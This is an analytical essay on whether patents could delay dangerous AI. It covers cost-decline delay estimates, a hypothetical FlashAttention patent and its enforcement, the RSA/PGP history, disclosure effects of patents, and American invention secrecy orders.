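None of these studies measures how much later a dangerous AI system would arrive if a patent kept everyone from using a particular technique. The speed at which AI gets cheaper allows a rough estimate. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs C to reach today will cost C/13ᵗ after t years.

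Now suppose a patent blocks a technique, and that AI costs k times as much without it. General progress will make up for the loss after d years, when 13ᵈ equals k. The delay is therefore

d = ln k / ln 13

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the technique saves so little that AI costs 1.2 times as much without it, the delay is 0.07 years, or about 26 days. If AI costs twice as much without it, the delay is 99 days. The field would stay that far behind for as long as the block lasted. Delays from separate techniques add up, so activists who wanted a full year would have to block about 14 techniques with a k of 1.2.

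The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone obeys the patent immediately, and nobody finds a substitute.
- The rest of AI research continues at the same speed.
- A capability arrives when its cost falls to a certain level.
- Costs fall because the technology improves.

The first assumption makes the estimate too high, because laboratories would look for substitutes and some would ignore the patent. If a substitute recovered half the savings of a technique with a k of 1.2, the delay would fall to about two weeks.

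The second assumption can make the estimate much too low. Many later methods were built on the transformer, so blocking it would have removed much more than its own savings. If a block slowed progress from 13-fold to 10-fold a year, each normal year's worth of progress would take 42 extra days, and these delays would add up. Patents on basic methods could therefore matter far more than patents on improvements such as FlashAttention.

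The third assumption is doubtful because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using models, and someone must train a model with a new capability before anyone can use it. The fourth is not quite true either. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra when they first reach a new level of performance, until competitors force the price down. If part of the decline comes from shrinking profits, the technology itself is improving more slowly than prices are falling, and losing a technique would cause a longer delay.

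The choice of rate also makes a large difference. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. The table applies the formula to these rates.

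| Yearly fall in cost | k = 1.2 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (Roodman and Bye, newly reached levels) | 15 days | 59 days | 195 days |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 26 days | 99 days | 328 days |
| 5-fold (*The Price of Progress*, low end) | 41 days | 157 days | 1.4 years |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | 91 days | 347 days | 3.2 years |

Zhu's index is sensitive to how one measures quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points a year. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models work through more text to reach an answer. The formula does not work with that measure, since there is no general price decline to make up for a lost technique. The fast rates seem more relevant to a new capability. At those rates, losing one ordinary technique to a patent causes a delay of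 weeks or a few months, even if everyone obeys the patent.

### A six-week delay at Anthropic

For comparison, Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while continuing its other research. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

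A patent on a technique with a k of 1.2 would thus gain about ten times as much time as Anthropic's delay, if it worked perfectly. This is partly because the formula assumes that every laboratory loses the technique permanently, whereas Anthropic delayed one training run and its researchers kept working. The two figures also come from very different models, so the comparison is only a rough guide to their relative size.

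A restriction that applies to every new model can slow AI more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

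In both cases, the delay to superintelligence is more than twice as long as the wait. When AI systems do much of the research, weaker systems take longer to produce the next generation, so the delay grows. A patent on a technique those systems depend on could have a similar effect, which the formula leaves out. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. By that standard, blocking a handful of techniques would not be nearly enough, even if the estimates in the table were several times too low.

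### Measuring patents in a secretive field

Galasso and Schankerman's data end in 2008, before the deep-learning boom and six years before *Alice* weakened software patents. Their main measure, citations in later patents, works poorly for AI because the leading language-model companies file few patents. Citations also don't show when a laboratory drops a project after reading a patent or secretly builds on a patented method. Research papers and public code would be better measures of open research, but they also leave out what happens inside companies.

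The patents in these studies could slow others down because their owners could often see who was using the invention. Anyone at an airfield could see Curtiss's wing flaps, but outsiders can't see a training method that a company runs on its own servers. Results from medical devices or consumer electronics therefore probably overstate how much a patent on such a method can slow others down. Dropout and the transformer spread rapidly, but Google is not known to have enforced its patents on them, so their spread doesn't show what enforcement would do.

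Researchers could repeat the examiner comparison with patent applications for machine-learning methods. They could count the later papers, public code and released models for similar methods assigned to lenient and strict examiners. They could also study the effect of *Alice*, which weakened software patents far more than computer hardware patents. If software patents had been a serious obstacle, work that built on patented software should have accelerated after 2014 compared with similar work on hardware.

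The pending lawsuits might provide more direct evidence. If Flinn won an order barring Anthropic and OpenAI from using a form of attention in the United States, researchers could compare the two companies' costs and release dates with those of laboratories in China, where American patents have no force. The comparison would show how large k is in practice and how quickly engineers find a substitute. Such lawsuits more often end in a settlement with a confidential fee, which would reveal neither.

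The best evidence is probably in the companies' own files. Records of methods that engineers abandoned or redesigned on a lawyer's advice would show whether patents change what a laboratory builds. The files would also show which unpublished methods rivals had to rediscover, and therefore whether secrecy slows the field more than patents do.

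## Whether a patent could stop a dangerous AI system

A patent can delay AI only if its owner can enforce it against laboratories. The forum post *Patent Trolling to Save the World* describes a hypothetical scenario in which an activist had patented FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention in transformers. Nearly every developer of language models benefits from this technique, so it is a good example for testing each step from the patent application to the final court order.

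### What the patent would cover

Attention gives a score to each pair of words in a text and uses the scores to calculate weighted averages. A text of 1,000 words has a million pairs. The standard method writes the whole table of scores to a chip's large but slow memory and reads it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) splits the table into blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory, so the chip never stores the whole table.

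This works because a chip can build up a weighted average in parts. Suppose the first block contains two words with weights of 1 and 3 and values of 10 and 20. The chip keeps the sum of the weighted values, 70, and the sum of the weights, 4. If the next block contains one word with a weight of 4 and a value of 30, the totals become 190 and 8. Dividing 190 by 8 gives 23.75, the same result as processing all three words at once. The real weights are exponentials of the scores and can grow too large for the chip to represent, so FlashAttention also tracks the highest score so far and rescales the totals when a higher one appears.

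In a test on the language model GPT-2, the method reduced the data moving in and out of slow memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. The attention computation took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, although the chip did 13% more arithmetic. The speedup was smaller for training a whole model, because attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues trained one model 15% faster than the previous record, and GPT-2 up to three times as fast as with common software.

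An activist's patent might claim a method in which a processor

1. loads the data for attention into fast memory one block at a time
2. updates running totals after each block
3. rescales the totals according to the highest score so far
4. never writes the full table of scores to slow memory.

A company would infringe this claim only by carrying out all four steps.

### Getting the patent

The team first posted *FlashAttention* on 27 May 2022, so it is prior art against anyone else who applied for a patent after that date. Two Google researchers, Rabe and Staats, had published a related method in December 2021 in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*. To give the activist the best chance, suppose they invented FlashAttention independently and applied in May 2021.

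The forum post raises the question of whether FlashAttention is an abstract idea or a product of engineering. The activist would have a good case that it is engineering. The method leaves the result of attention unchanged and improves how the chip handles data, much as the database in *Enfish* improved the computer itself. The link to a chip's memory would also help in Europe and China. A claim to the running totals with no mention of memory would probably fail because it would look like mathematics.

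Obviousness would be a bigger problem. Dao and colleagues write that they applied "two well-established techniques". Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA had published the running calculation in 2018. In 2019 another group had postponed the division to the end so that less data moved between chips. Rabe and Staats learned of that work only after posting their own paper. An accused company would argue that any skilled engineer could have combined these pieces. The activist could reply that transformers had been valuable for years before anyone did so. American courts accept others' long failure to produce an invention as evidence that it was not obvious.

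If the patent office took 26 months, the activist's protection would begin in July 2023. By then Dao and colleagues' code had been freely available for a year, and OpenAI had released GPT-4. FlashAttention has since become part of PyTorch, the most popular software for building neural networks, according to Together AI's *Stanford Open Source Software Award*.

### Finding infringers

A chatbot's customers see only its answers. They could not tell from the answers whether the company used FlashAttention, because it computes exactly the same function as standard attention. A fast or cheap service might make the activist suspicious, but many other improvements could explain the speed or low price.

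An American court can order a defendant to hand over source code, but the patent owner must first present enough facts to make infringement plausible. Research papers, job advertisements and former employees might provide those facts. Developers who publish their training code would be the easiest to catch. The patent would therefore be a greater threat to open-source projects and start-ups that share their work than to a secretive company with a far more capable model.

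### Designing around the patent

A company that learned of the patent could try to leave out one of the four steps. Rabe and Staats's software computes attention in blocks but summarises each block separately and combines the summaries at the end, so it arguably avoids the running totals in step 2. It saves a great deal of memory, but according to Dao and colleagues it is no faster than standard attention. A company that switched to it would therefore lose FlashAttention's speed, which is most of its value.

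Later work offers a better way to avoid the patent, at least for some models. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a program that adjusts the scores by a fixed amount instead of by the highest score so far, which removes the repeated rescaling in step 3. When every word can attend to every other, the program's first pass runs 13% faster than that of FlashAttention-4, a recent version of the original. Chatbots mostly use causal attention, in which a word can attend only to earlier ones. In that case, the program takes its reference score from the first block and makes corrections only when necessary, and its first pass is 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4's. A court might decide that these occasional corrections still amount to rescaling.

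The activist could make such escapes harder by leaving step 3 out of the claim. But a broader claim covers more of the earlier work, so it would be easier to invalidate.

AI systems can also search for alternatives. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to speed up attention on NVIDIA chips. In seven days without human help, it explored more than 500 ideas and produced programs up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. The agent had FlashAttention-4's source code, and its programs may well use all four steps in the claim, so the experiment does not show that an agent can avoid a patent. But a company could give a similar agent the text of the claim and tell it to find a method that omits at least one of those steps.

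Patent owners can write new claims to cover designs that their earlier claims missed. A participant in the LessWrong thread *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly?* thought that Google's transformer patent did not cover OpenAI's decoder-only models, but in January 2024 Google received a patent on decoder-only networks (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks*, 2024). An activist with a pending application could likewise write later claims to cover a rival's design, if the original application described that design.

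### The lawsuit and the remedy

Each side in an American patent case normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. A high-stakes case usually costs several million dollars. Some lawyers accept a share of the damages instead of a fee, but they would have little reason to work for an owner who wants a ban and refuses to settle for money. The defendants could also afford a long fight. Calvin and Leung report that Apple and Google each spent more on patent battles in 2011 than on research and development.

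If the activist won, a judge would decide whether to order the company to stop. Before 2006, the Federal Circuit granted such injunctions almost automatically. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *eBay v. MercExchange*, which WIPO reproduces in full. MercExchange owned a patent on an electronic marketplace and had won a jury verdict against eBay. The Court ruled that a patent owner who wants an injunction must show four things:

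- The infringement has caused it irreparable injury.
- Money would not be adequate compensation.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

The justices also rejected the opposite rule, that an owner who makes no product can never get an injunction. They cited a 1908 case in which the Court had held that even owners who unreasonably left their patents unused could get injunctions. An activist who wants to keep a technology off the market could rely on that case. But Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, thought that money may well be enough, without an injunction, when the invention is only a small part of a product and the owner uses the threat of an injunction to demand excessive fees. The activist would not be demanding fees, but the first condition would still apply because FlashAttention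 is a small part of a chatbot.

A dispute between Collision Communications, which makes no products, and Samsung shows how hard the last two conditions can be to meet. Collision won $445 million in damages and asked for an injunction. The USPTO and the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that courts should not automatically refuse injunctions to patent owners like Collision. Judge Rodney Gilstrap agreed with that principle and found that Collision had proved that its injury was irreparable and that money would be inadequate. He still refused the injunction in May 2026 because of the hardship to Samsung and the public interest (Crouch, 2026, *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways*). ip fray's *Judge Gilstrap denies injunction against Samsung, but accepts NPE’s “design-win” argument* (2026) found no sign that the government's statement had affected the result. Two months earlier, Alston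 & Bird (2026) had noted that none of the cases in which the government filed such a statement had yet led to an injunction.

An activist would face similar objections. Shutting down a popular chatbot would do its maker and users much more immediate harm than the infringement would do to a nonprofit with no products. The activist could argue that the public interest favours stopping dangerous AI, but FlashAttention also speeds up harmless models, including medical ones. Licensing the patent to harmless users would weaken the activist's claim that money is inadequate compensation for infringement, but refusing everyone would increase the harm to the public.

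Congress could improve the activist's chances by passing the RESTORE Act. Fenwick's *Reassessing Irreparable Harm* describes this bill, under which courts would presume that a patent owner who proves infringement should get a permanent injunction. The defendant could still rebut the presumption, probably with the same arguments about hardship and the public interest.

Without an injunction, the court would probably set a royalty for future use. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computing and would spend $1.15 billion without FlashAttention. It would rather pay any royalty below $150 million a year than give up the method. Courts usually base royalties on what the two sides would have agreed in advance, and no sensible company would have agreed to pay more than it saves. The company would therefore pay the royalty and keep using FlashAttention. A judge can triple the damages for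 deliberate infringement, which might persuade the company to redesign its software, but it could still develop more capable models.

### Governments and universities

Section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, lets the American government and its authorised contractors use patented inventions without the owner's permission. The owner can only sue for compensation in a special court, though a nonprofit that wins may also recover its legal costs. The Congressional Research Service (1989) compares this arrangement to eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for payment.

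If officials thought a company's AI was vital to national defence, they could authorise the company to use FlashAttention for that work. The activist could still sue over the company's ordinary commercial products, but could not use the patent to stop an American military system, perhaps the kind an activist would most want to stop.

Universities have much less protection. After the physicist John Madey resigned from Duke, the university kept using laboratory equipment that his patents covered. A trial judge accepted Duke's defence that it used the equipment for research, but the Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). According to UNCTAD's *Madey v. Duke University, 307 F.3d 1351 (Fed. Cir. 2002)* (2020), the defence covers only amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry, and not work that furthers an institution's legitimate business,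 even if the institution makes no profit.

Training language models is part of the business of a modern computer science department, so an activist could sue Duke or Stanford over FlashAttention. Public universities such as Berkeley are harder to sue, because the Constitution generally protects American states and their institutions from patent suits for damages.

Many European countries allow experiments on a patented invention, for example to find out whether it works or how to improve it. The exemption usually doesn't cover using the invention as a tool to study something else. A European laboratory could therefore test FlashAttention itself, but might need a licence to train a chatbot with it if the activist held a patent there. In the *New York University Law Review*, Weschler reports predictions that *Madey* would push American research towards countries with less strict patent laws.

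### Foreign laboratories and downloaded models

To stop a laboratory in China, the activist would need a Chinese patent and would have to enforce it in a Chinese court against a company that the Chinese government may consider strategically important. Chinese law also allows compulsory licences if an owner fails without good reason to use a patent for three years after the grant, so an activist who refused all licences would clearly be at risk of one.

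A model that a foreign laboratory trained with FlashAttention could still reach American users. American patent law covers imported products made with a patented process, but the Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that this applies only to physical goods, not information. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), it held that the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports, has no power over digital transmissions. Both protections therefore probably exclude downloaded model weights.

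An American who ran the downloaded model with FlashAttention would infringe the patent, but could switch to standard attention, which would make the model slower and leave its answers essentially the same. The activist would also have to identify users who run the model privately. Suing a website that distributes FlashAttention might get its copy of the code taken down, but copies in other countries would remain online.

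Patents would deter criminals even less. Patent infringement is not a crime in the United States, so the police would not investigate it, and a court could only order the infringer to pay damages or stop. Patents are therefore weakest against the people whose misuse of AI causes the most concern.

### RSA and PGP

Encryption software faced a patent and export controls at the same time. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invented RSA, a method that lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key while only the holder of a private key can read it. To encrypt a number m and decrypt the result c, a computer calculates

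c = mᵉ mod n and m = cᵈ mod n

where n is the product of two prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. For example, with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ is 64 and dividing 64 by 33 leaves 31. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves 4 again. Real keys use primes that are hundreds of digits long, so outsiders can't work out d from n and e.

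MIT received an American patent on RSA in 1983. The inventors had described the method publicly before MIT applied, which ruled out patents in most other countries. American law also treated strong encryption as a weapon and prohibited its export without permission.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that used RSA to encrypt email. He had no licence for the RSA patent, and he wrote in the manual that users were responsible for getting one. He gave the program away with its source code. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad.

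RSA Data Security, the company that licensed the patent, threatened Zimmermann with legal action. He agreed to stop distributing the program himself, but this did little to prevent its spread. Volunteers in several countries helped improve it and released version 2.0 from outside the United States in September 1992. American businesses were more cautious, and from 1993 they could buy a commercial version from ViaCrypt, which already had an RSA licence.

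The patent dispute over the free version ended in a compromise. In 1994 MIT began distributing a new version that used RSA Data Security's own code, which the company licensed free for non-commercial use. From that September, the new version produced messages that older versions could not read, which pushed American users towards the licensed program. A programmer in Norway maintained an international version without the licensed code. In September 2000, two weeks before the patent expired, RSA's owner gave up its rights.

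Export controls also failed to contain PGP. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the source code as a book, since the export rules did not apply to printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

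The patent influenced what American companies sold and which version of PGP many Americans used, but it did not keep strong encryption from people who wanted it. Foreign states may not have needed PGP, since a mathematician at a British intelligence agency had secretly discovered a method equivalent to the patented one in 1973.

PGP is an imperfect comparison for AI. RSA's owners wanted licence fees, so they had a reason to compromise, whereas an activist using a patent to stop AI would refuse. PGP also ran on a home computer, while training a leading AI model takes huge data centres that only a few companies can afford. Those companies are easier to find and sue than thousands of PGP users. But once someone has published a model's weights, stopping them from spreading is much like stopping PGP.

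### The dispute over distillation

American AI companies now face a similar problem with foreign competitors, but their response barely involves patents. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training on the answers of American models.

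Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

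Terms of service are better suited than patents to stopping distillation. Google holds an American patent on a form of distillation, but it does not cover training in China. Anyone who distils a closed American model needs the model's answers, which come from an American company's servers. If the company notices suspicious patterns, it can close the accounts without proving infringement or waiting for a judge.

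These terms have serious weaknesses too. A Chinese company can open new accounts under false names or buy answers through intermediaries, and an American firm would struggle to collect damages from it in China. Someone who downloads the finished Chinese model hasn't accepted the American firm's terms at all. Companies therefore also try to detect distillation as it happens, and some have asked the American government to take measures such as restricting the sale of advanced chips.

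### Products within a patent's reach

Patents work best against a product sold openly in a country where the patent applies. Suppose an activist held a patent on a way for cameras to recognise people by how they walk. They could buy a camera, take it apart and compare it with the patent's claims. The manufacturer would be easy to find and able to pay damages, and the shops selling its camera would want to avoid legal trouble. Even without an injunction, a lawsuit might keep the camera off the market if the manufacturer could not easily redesign it and decided that the remaining profit was not worth the risk. The police could ask for federal authorisation only when using the camera for federal work, so a local police department would not automatically have the same protection as the Pentagon.

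Physical imports are also easier to block than downloads. The U.S. International Trade Commission can order customs officers to stop infringing goods at the border, and it does not have to apply the *eBay* test. But the patent's owner must show that an American industry related to the patent exists or is being established, for example through substantial investment in factories, research or licensing. An activist who had bought a patent only to stop people from using the invention would find this difficult, but a company that made a competing camera in the United States might not.

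AI chips are another physical target, and they matter more for the most capable models. Only a few companies can design and manufacture them, and a patent owner can examine a chip for infringement once it is on sale. A patent on an essential part of chip production could in principle affect many laboratories at once. But such patents mostly belong to companies that sell chips or the machines that make them. An activist would have to persuade one of these companies to give up sales, or beat the industry's own engineers to an invention that the whole industry needs.

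## Whether patenting spreads dangerous knowledge

An activist who patents a dangerous method to suppress it also has to publish it. Whether this spreads dangerous knowledge depends on how much people learn from patents, and on whether they would soon have learned the same thing from a research paper, a product or their own work.

### Patent libraries and publication at 18 months

Before the internet, inventors who wanted to read full patents had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of the few libraries that received copies. Between 1975 and 1997 the office added libraries until every state had at least one. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) used this expansion to separate the effect of reading patents from the effect of owning them. Patent rights were the same across the country, but access to the documents improved only near the new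 libraries. The paper compared the areas around these libraries with those around similar libraries in the same state that received other government documents but not patents.

In the five years after a library began to receive patents, inventors within 15 miles obtained about 18% more patents than expected from comparison areas, or 3.2 more a year for every 100,000 people. Other ways of choosing the comparison areas gave increases of 8% to 20%. There was no increase beyond 50 miles. The additional patents mostly used technical words that had appeared in patents elsewhere but were new to the area, which suggests that inventors were picking up ideas from their reading. Some of the increase may still have come from people learning how to apply for a patent rather than how to invent something.

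Most of the increase was in chemistry, where a patent often shows the exact structure of a molecule. Furman and colleagues describe how Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better antibiotic and was about to give up when its chemists came across a Yugoslav company's patent on a suitable molecule. Pfizer applied for a patent on a modified version within six months of that patent's publication. In a survey the researchers cite, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours in chemistry but only three in electrical engineering, the field probably closer to AI.

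Another study, *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022), measured what happens when patent applications become public sooner. The American patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, which took about three and a half years in 2000. A 1999 law required it to publish most new applications after 18 months, although 26 Nobel laureates had warned the Senate that this would harm inventors. The study examined 316,563 American applications from around the time of the change. Each had a "twin" in Europe, an application for the same invention at an office that already published after 18 months. Growing interest in an invention should have raised citations to both twins, so comparing them helped isolate the effect of earlier publication.

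After the change, later patents cited the American twins 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first citations came 25% to 29% sooner. Patents on nearly identical inventions became less alike, while patents on more distantly related ones became more alike. One would expect this if inventors were learning from each other's applications and avoiding duplicate work.

The European office had already published these inventions, so the study measured only the effect of publishing them again in the United States. Many American inventors apparently did not read the European publications. A foreign intelligence service or a large laboratory would read them, so it would gain less from the American publication. But Hegde and colleagues found the largest effects in fields where many applicants opted out of early publication. Publication therefore seems to spread the most knowledge where companies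 most want secrecy, and many AI companies want to keep their training methods secret.

### What a patent adds to a research paper

AI researchers often publish their methods anyway. In 2020 Calvin and Leung observed that Google, Microsoft, Baidu and other large holders of AI patents also presented their work at conferences and released much of their code. A paper usually comes out before the patent application is published, and it includes experiments that a patent can leave out. Someone who wanted to use DeepMind's method for preventing catastrophic forgetting would learn more from the 2017 paper than from the patent claims.

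Patents can also be a poor way to learn about a technology. Legal scholars cited by Furman and colleagues argue that applicants word patents to reveal as little as possible, and that many engineers avoid reading them for fear of higher damages if they infringe. But that fear won't deter a criminal, or a laboratory in a country where the patent doesn't apply. Language models have also made it much easier to search millions of documents. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) calls patent filings the world's largest database of open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can gather from public sources.

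A patent on an AI method is most likely to spread dangerous knowledge if the developer would otherwise have kept the method secret and the patent describes it in detail. OpenAI's patents mostly don't meet these conditions, because they cover training only in broad terms. An activist's patent on a dangerous training method would meet them, since a court would probably reject a vague patent.

The activist could also reveal the method without getting a patent, because the patent office publishes most applications whether or not it later grants them. Calvin and Leung report that the office initially rejected more than 90% of AI-related applications in the years before their paper, compared with 48% of all applications, though many applicants overcome a first rejection by narrowing their claims.

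Opting out of early publication would reduce this danger, because an application that the office rejects would then stay secret. But the activist would have to give up patents in most other countries, and the method would still become public if the office granted the patent. If the grant takes 26 months, the method stays secret only eight months longer than it would with normal publication.

### Szilard's secret patent

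The physicist Leo Szilard faced this problem with the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off others and together they release a huge amount of energy. He thought of it in 1933, after fleeing from Germany to London, and applied for British patents the next year. But he feared what Germany might do with the idea if the patent office published it. British law let inventors assign a patent to the War Office or the Admiralty, which could keep it secret. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, and the public could not read it until 1949.

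The Admiralty could keep Szilard's patent secret, but it could not stop others from discovering the physics. Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin, who had not seen his patent, discovered that uranium atoms could split, and physicists in several countries soon realised that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing their results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway and applied for its own patents.

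American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Two years later Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that work on the subject had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Secrecy had concealed the results but drawn attention to their importance. The same could happen if AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on one line of research.

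### Inventions that cannot be patented

After the war, the United States took nuclear weapons out of the patent system. WIPO's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities* lists two sections of American nuclear law among the security exceptions to patent rights. One, section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act, rules out patents on inventions that are useful solely in atomic weapons. An invention that also has peaceful uses, such as a component that works in both reactors and bombs, can still qualify for a patent. But the patent gives its owner no rights over the invention's use in atomic weapons, so the owner could not stop weapons makers from using it.

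The same section requires people who invent certain nuclear technology to report it to the government if they do not apply for a patent, so officials can learn of an invention even if its owner prefers to keep it a trade secret. Patent law has no comparable rule for AI.

Many other countries can refuse patents on moral grounds. Article 27.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, lets a country refuse a patent if it needs to prevent the invention's commercial use to protect public order or morality, which includes protecting life and health. Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention excludes inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to public order or morality. Under both treaties, a legal ban on that use is not enough by itself to justify refusing a patent.

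The European Patent Office's guidelines give anti-personnel mines as an example of an invention to refuse. Under the same guidelines, a method of opening locked safes is acceptable because locksmiths have a legitimate need for it. Most AI training methods also have harmless uses, so they are closer to the safe-opening method. American law has no general exclusion of this kind. In 1999 the Federal Circuit ruled that a drinks dispenser's potential to mislead customers about where their drink came from was not enough to invalidate its patent.

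Refusing a patent does not prohibit anyone from using the invention. It may reduce a mine manufacturer's profit, but it leaves competitors free to copy the design wherever mines are legal. The United States uses a separate criminal law to keep atomic weapons out of private hands. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous AI system would likewise need a law against building or using it.

A refusal on moral grounds also usually comes too late to keep an invention secret. The European Patent Office normally publishes an application before deciding whether to grant the patent, though it may omit passages that are contrary to public order or morality.

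### How an American secrecy order works

The United States can stop a patent application from becoming public under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The procedure has six steps.

1. Patent office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, reports that the government keeps the current list secret. The 1971 list included chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats.
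2. The staff send possible matches to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue an order, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The agency therefore makes the real decision.
3. The order forbids the applicant, and others who know of the invention, to disclose it without permission. An examiner continues to assess the application, but the office does not publish it or grant a patent. Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, puts the penalty for disclosure at a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.
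4. The order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed any number of times. In wartime it remains in force until a year after the fighting ends, under the statute that FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* reproduces.
5. The applicant can ask for permission to disclose the invention or for an end to the order, and can appeal a refusal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks such requests rarely succeed, partly because applicants may not know what caused the concern.
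6. The applicant can claim compensation from the agency and, if necessary, sue for it. A congressional report in 1980 called this right "more illusory than real". Hansen, a patent attorney, explains that a court won't pay for speculative losses, and that an inventor who could never sell the invention has little evidence of its value.

Patent secrecy orders come in three types. The mildest lets the applicant use the technical information widely and apply for patents in certain countries, as long as nobody exports the information unlawfully. A stricter type treats the application like other classified material, and a general order covers cases that fit neither.

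The latest official table in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* covers fiscal year 2024. At the end of that year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. The office issued 356 new orders that year, compared with 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. The Navy requested 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113. None of the 356 were "John Doe" orders, the official term for orders on private inventors. Hansen gives a total of 6,543 orders for fiscal year 2025, with 18 new ones on private inventors.

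New secrecy orders are rare even at the higher 2024 rate of about one per 1,700 applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) says that only about 50 of 600,000 yearly applications end up under an order, which is close to the 2020 figure but far below the 2024 one. The article also cites a former commissioner's statement that only a few dozen of his office's roughly 10,000 employees handle this work.

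No secrecy order on an AI invention is publicly known. Some may exist without the public knowing, because the official table does not list technologies and people who receive orders are not allowed to describe their inventions.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

In the spring of 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a device for encrypting data. A group of inventors in Seattle received another on a scrambler to keep radio and telephone conversations private. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had requested both orders.

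Neither the university nor the Seattle group had developed its invention for the government. Davida could no longer discuss part of his research freely, and the university's chancellor protested. The Seattle inventors, who had hoped to sell their scrambler to ordinary customers, took their case to the press. The government withdrew the order on Davida's device in June and the order on the scrambler in October.

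The director of the NSA conceded in 1979 that if an inventor under a secrecy order had instead published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order" (quoted in Nestor). An order on RSA, for example, would have protected little, because its inventors had already described it publicly. Researchers who tried to patent their work thus faced a restriction that they could have avoided by publishing it first.

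In 1981 a study group with members from universities and the NSA proposed that cryptographers send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The proposal covered work that nobody had tried to patent, but researchers could choose whether to comply.

### Eleven thousand secret inventions

The United States used secrecy orders far more widely in the Second World War. Gross (2022) estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the patent office issued about 11,200 of them, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber, fuel production and nuclear technology. At the height of the war, more than half of the applications in the most sensitive categories became secret. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four reviewing agencies had to agree to lift one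 early.

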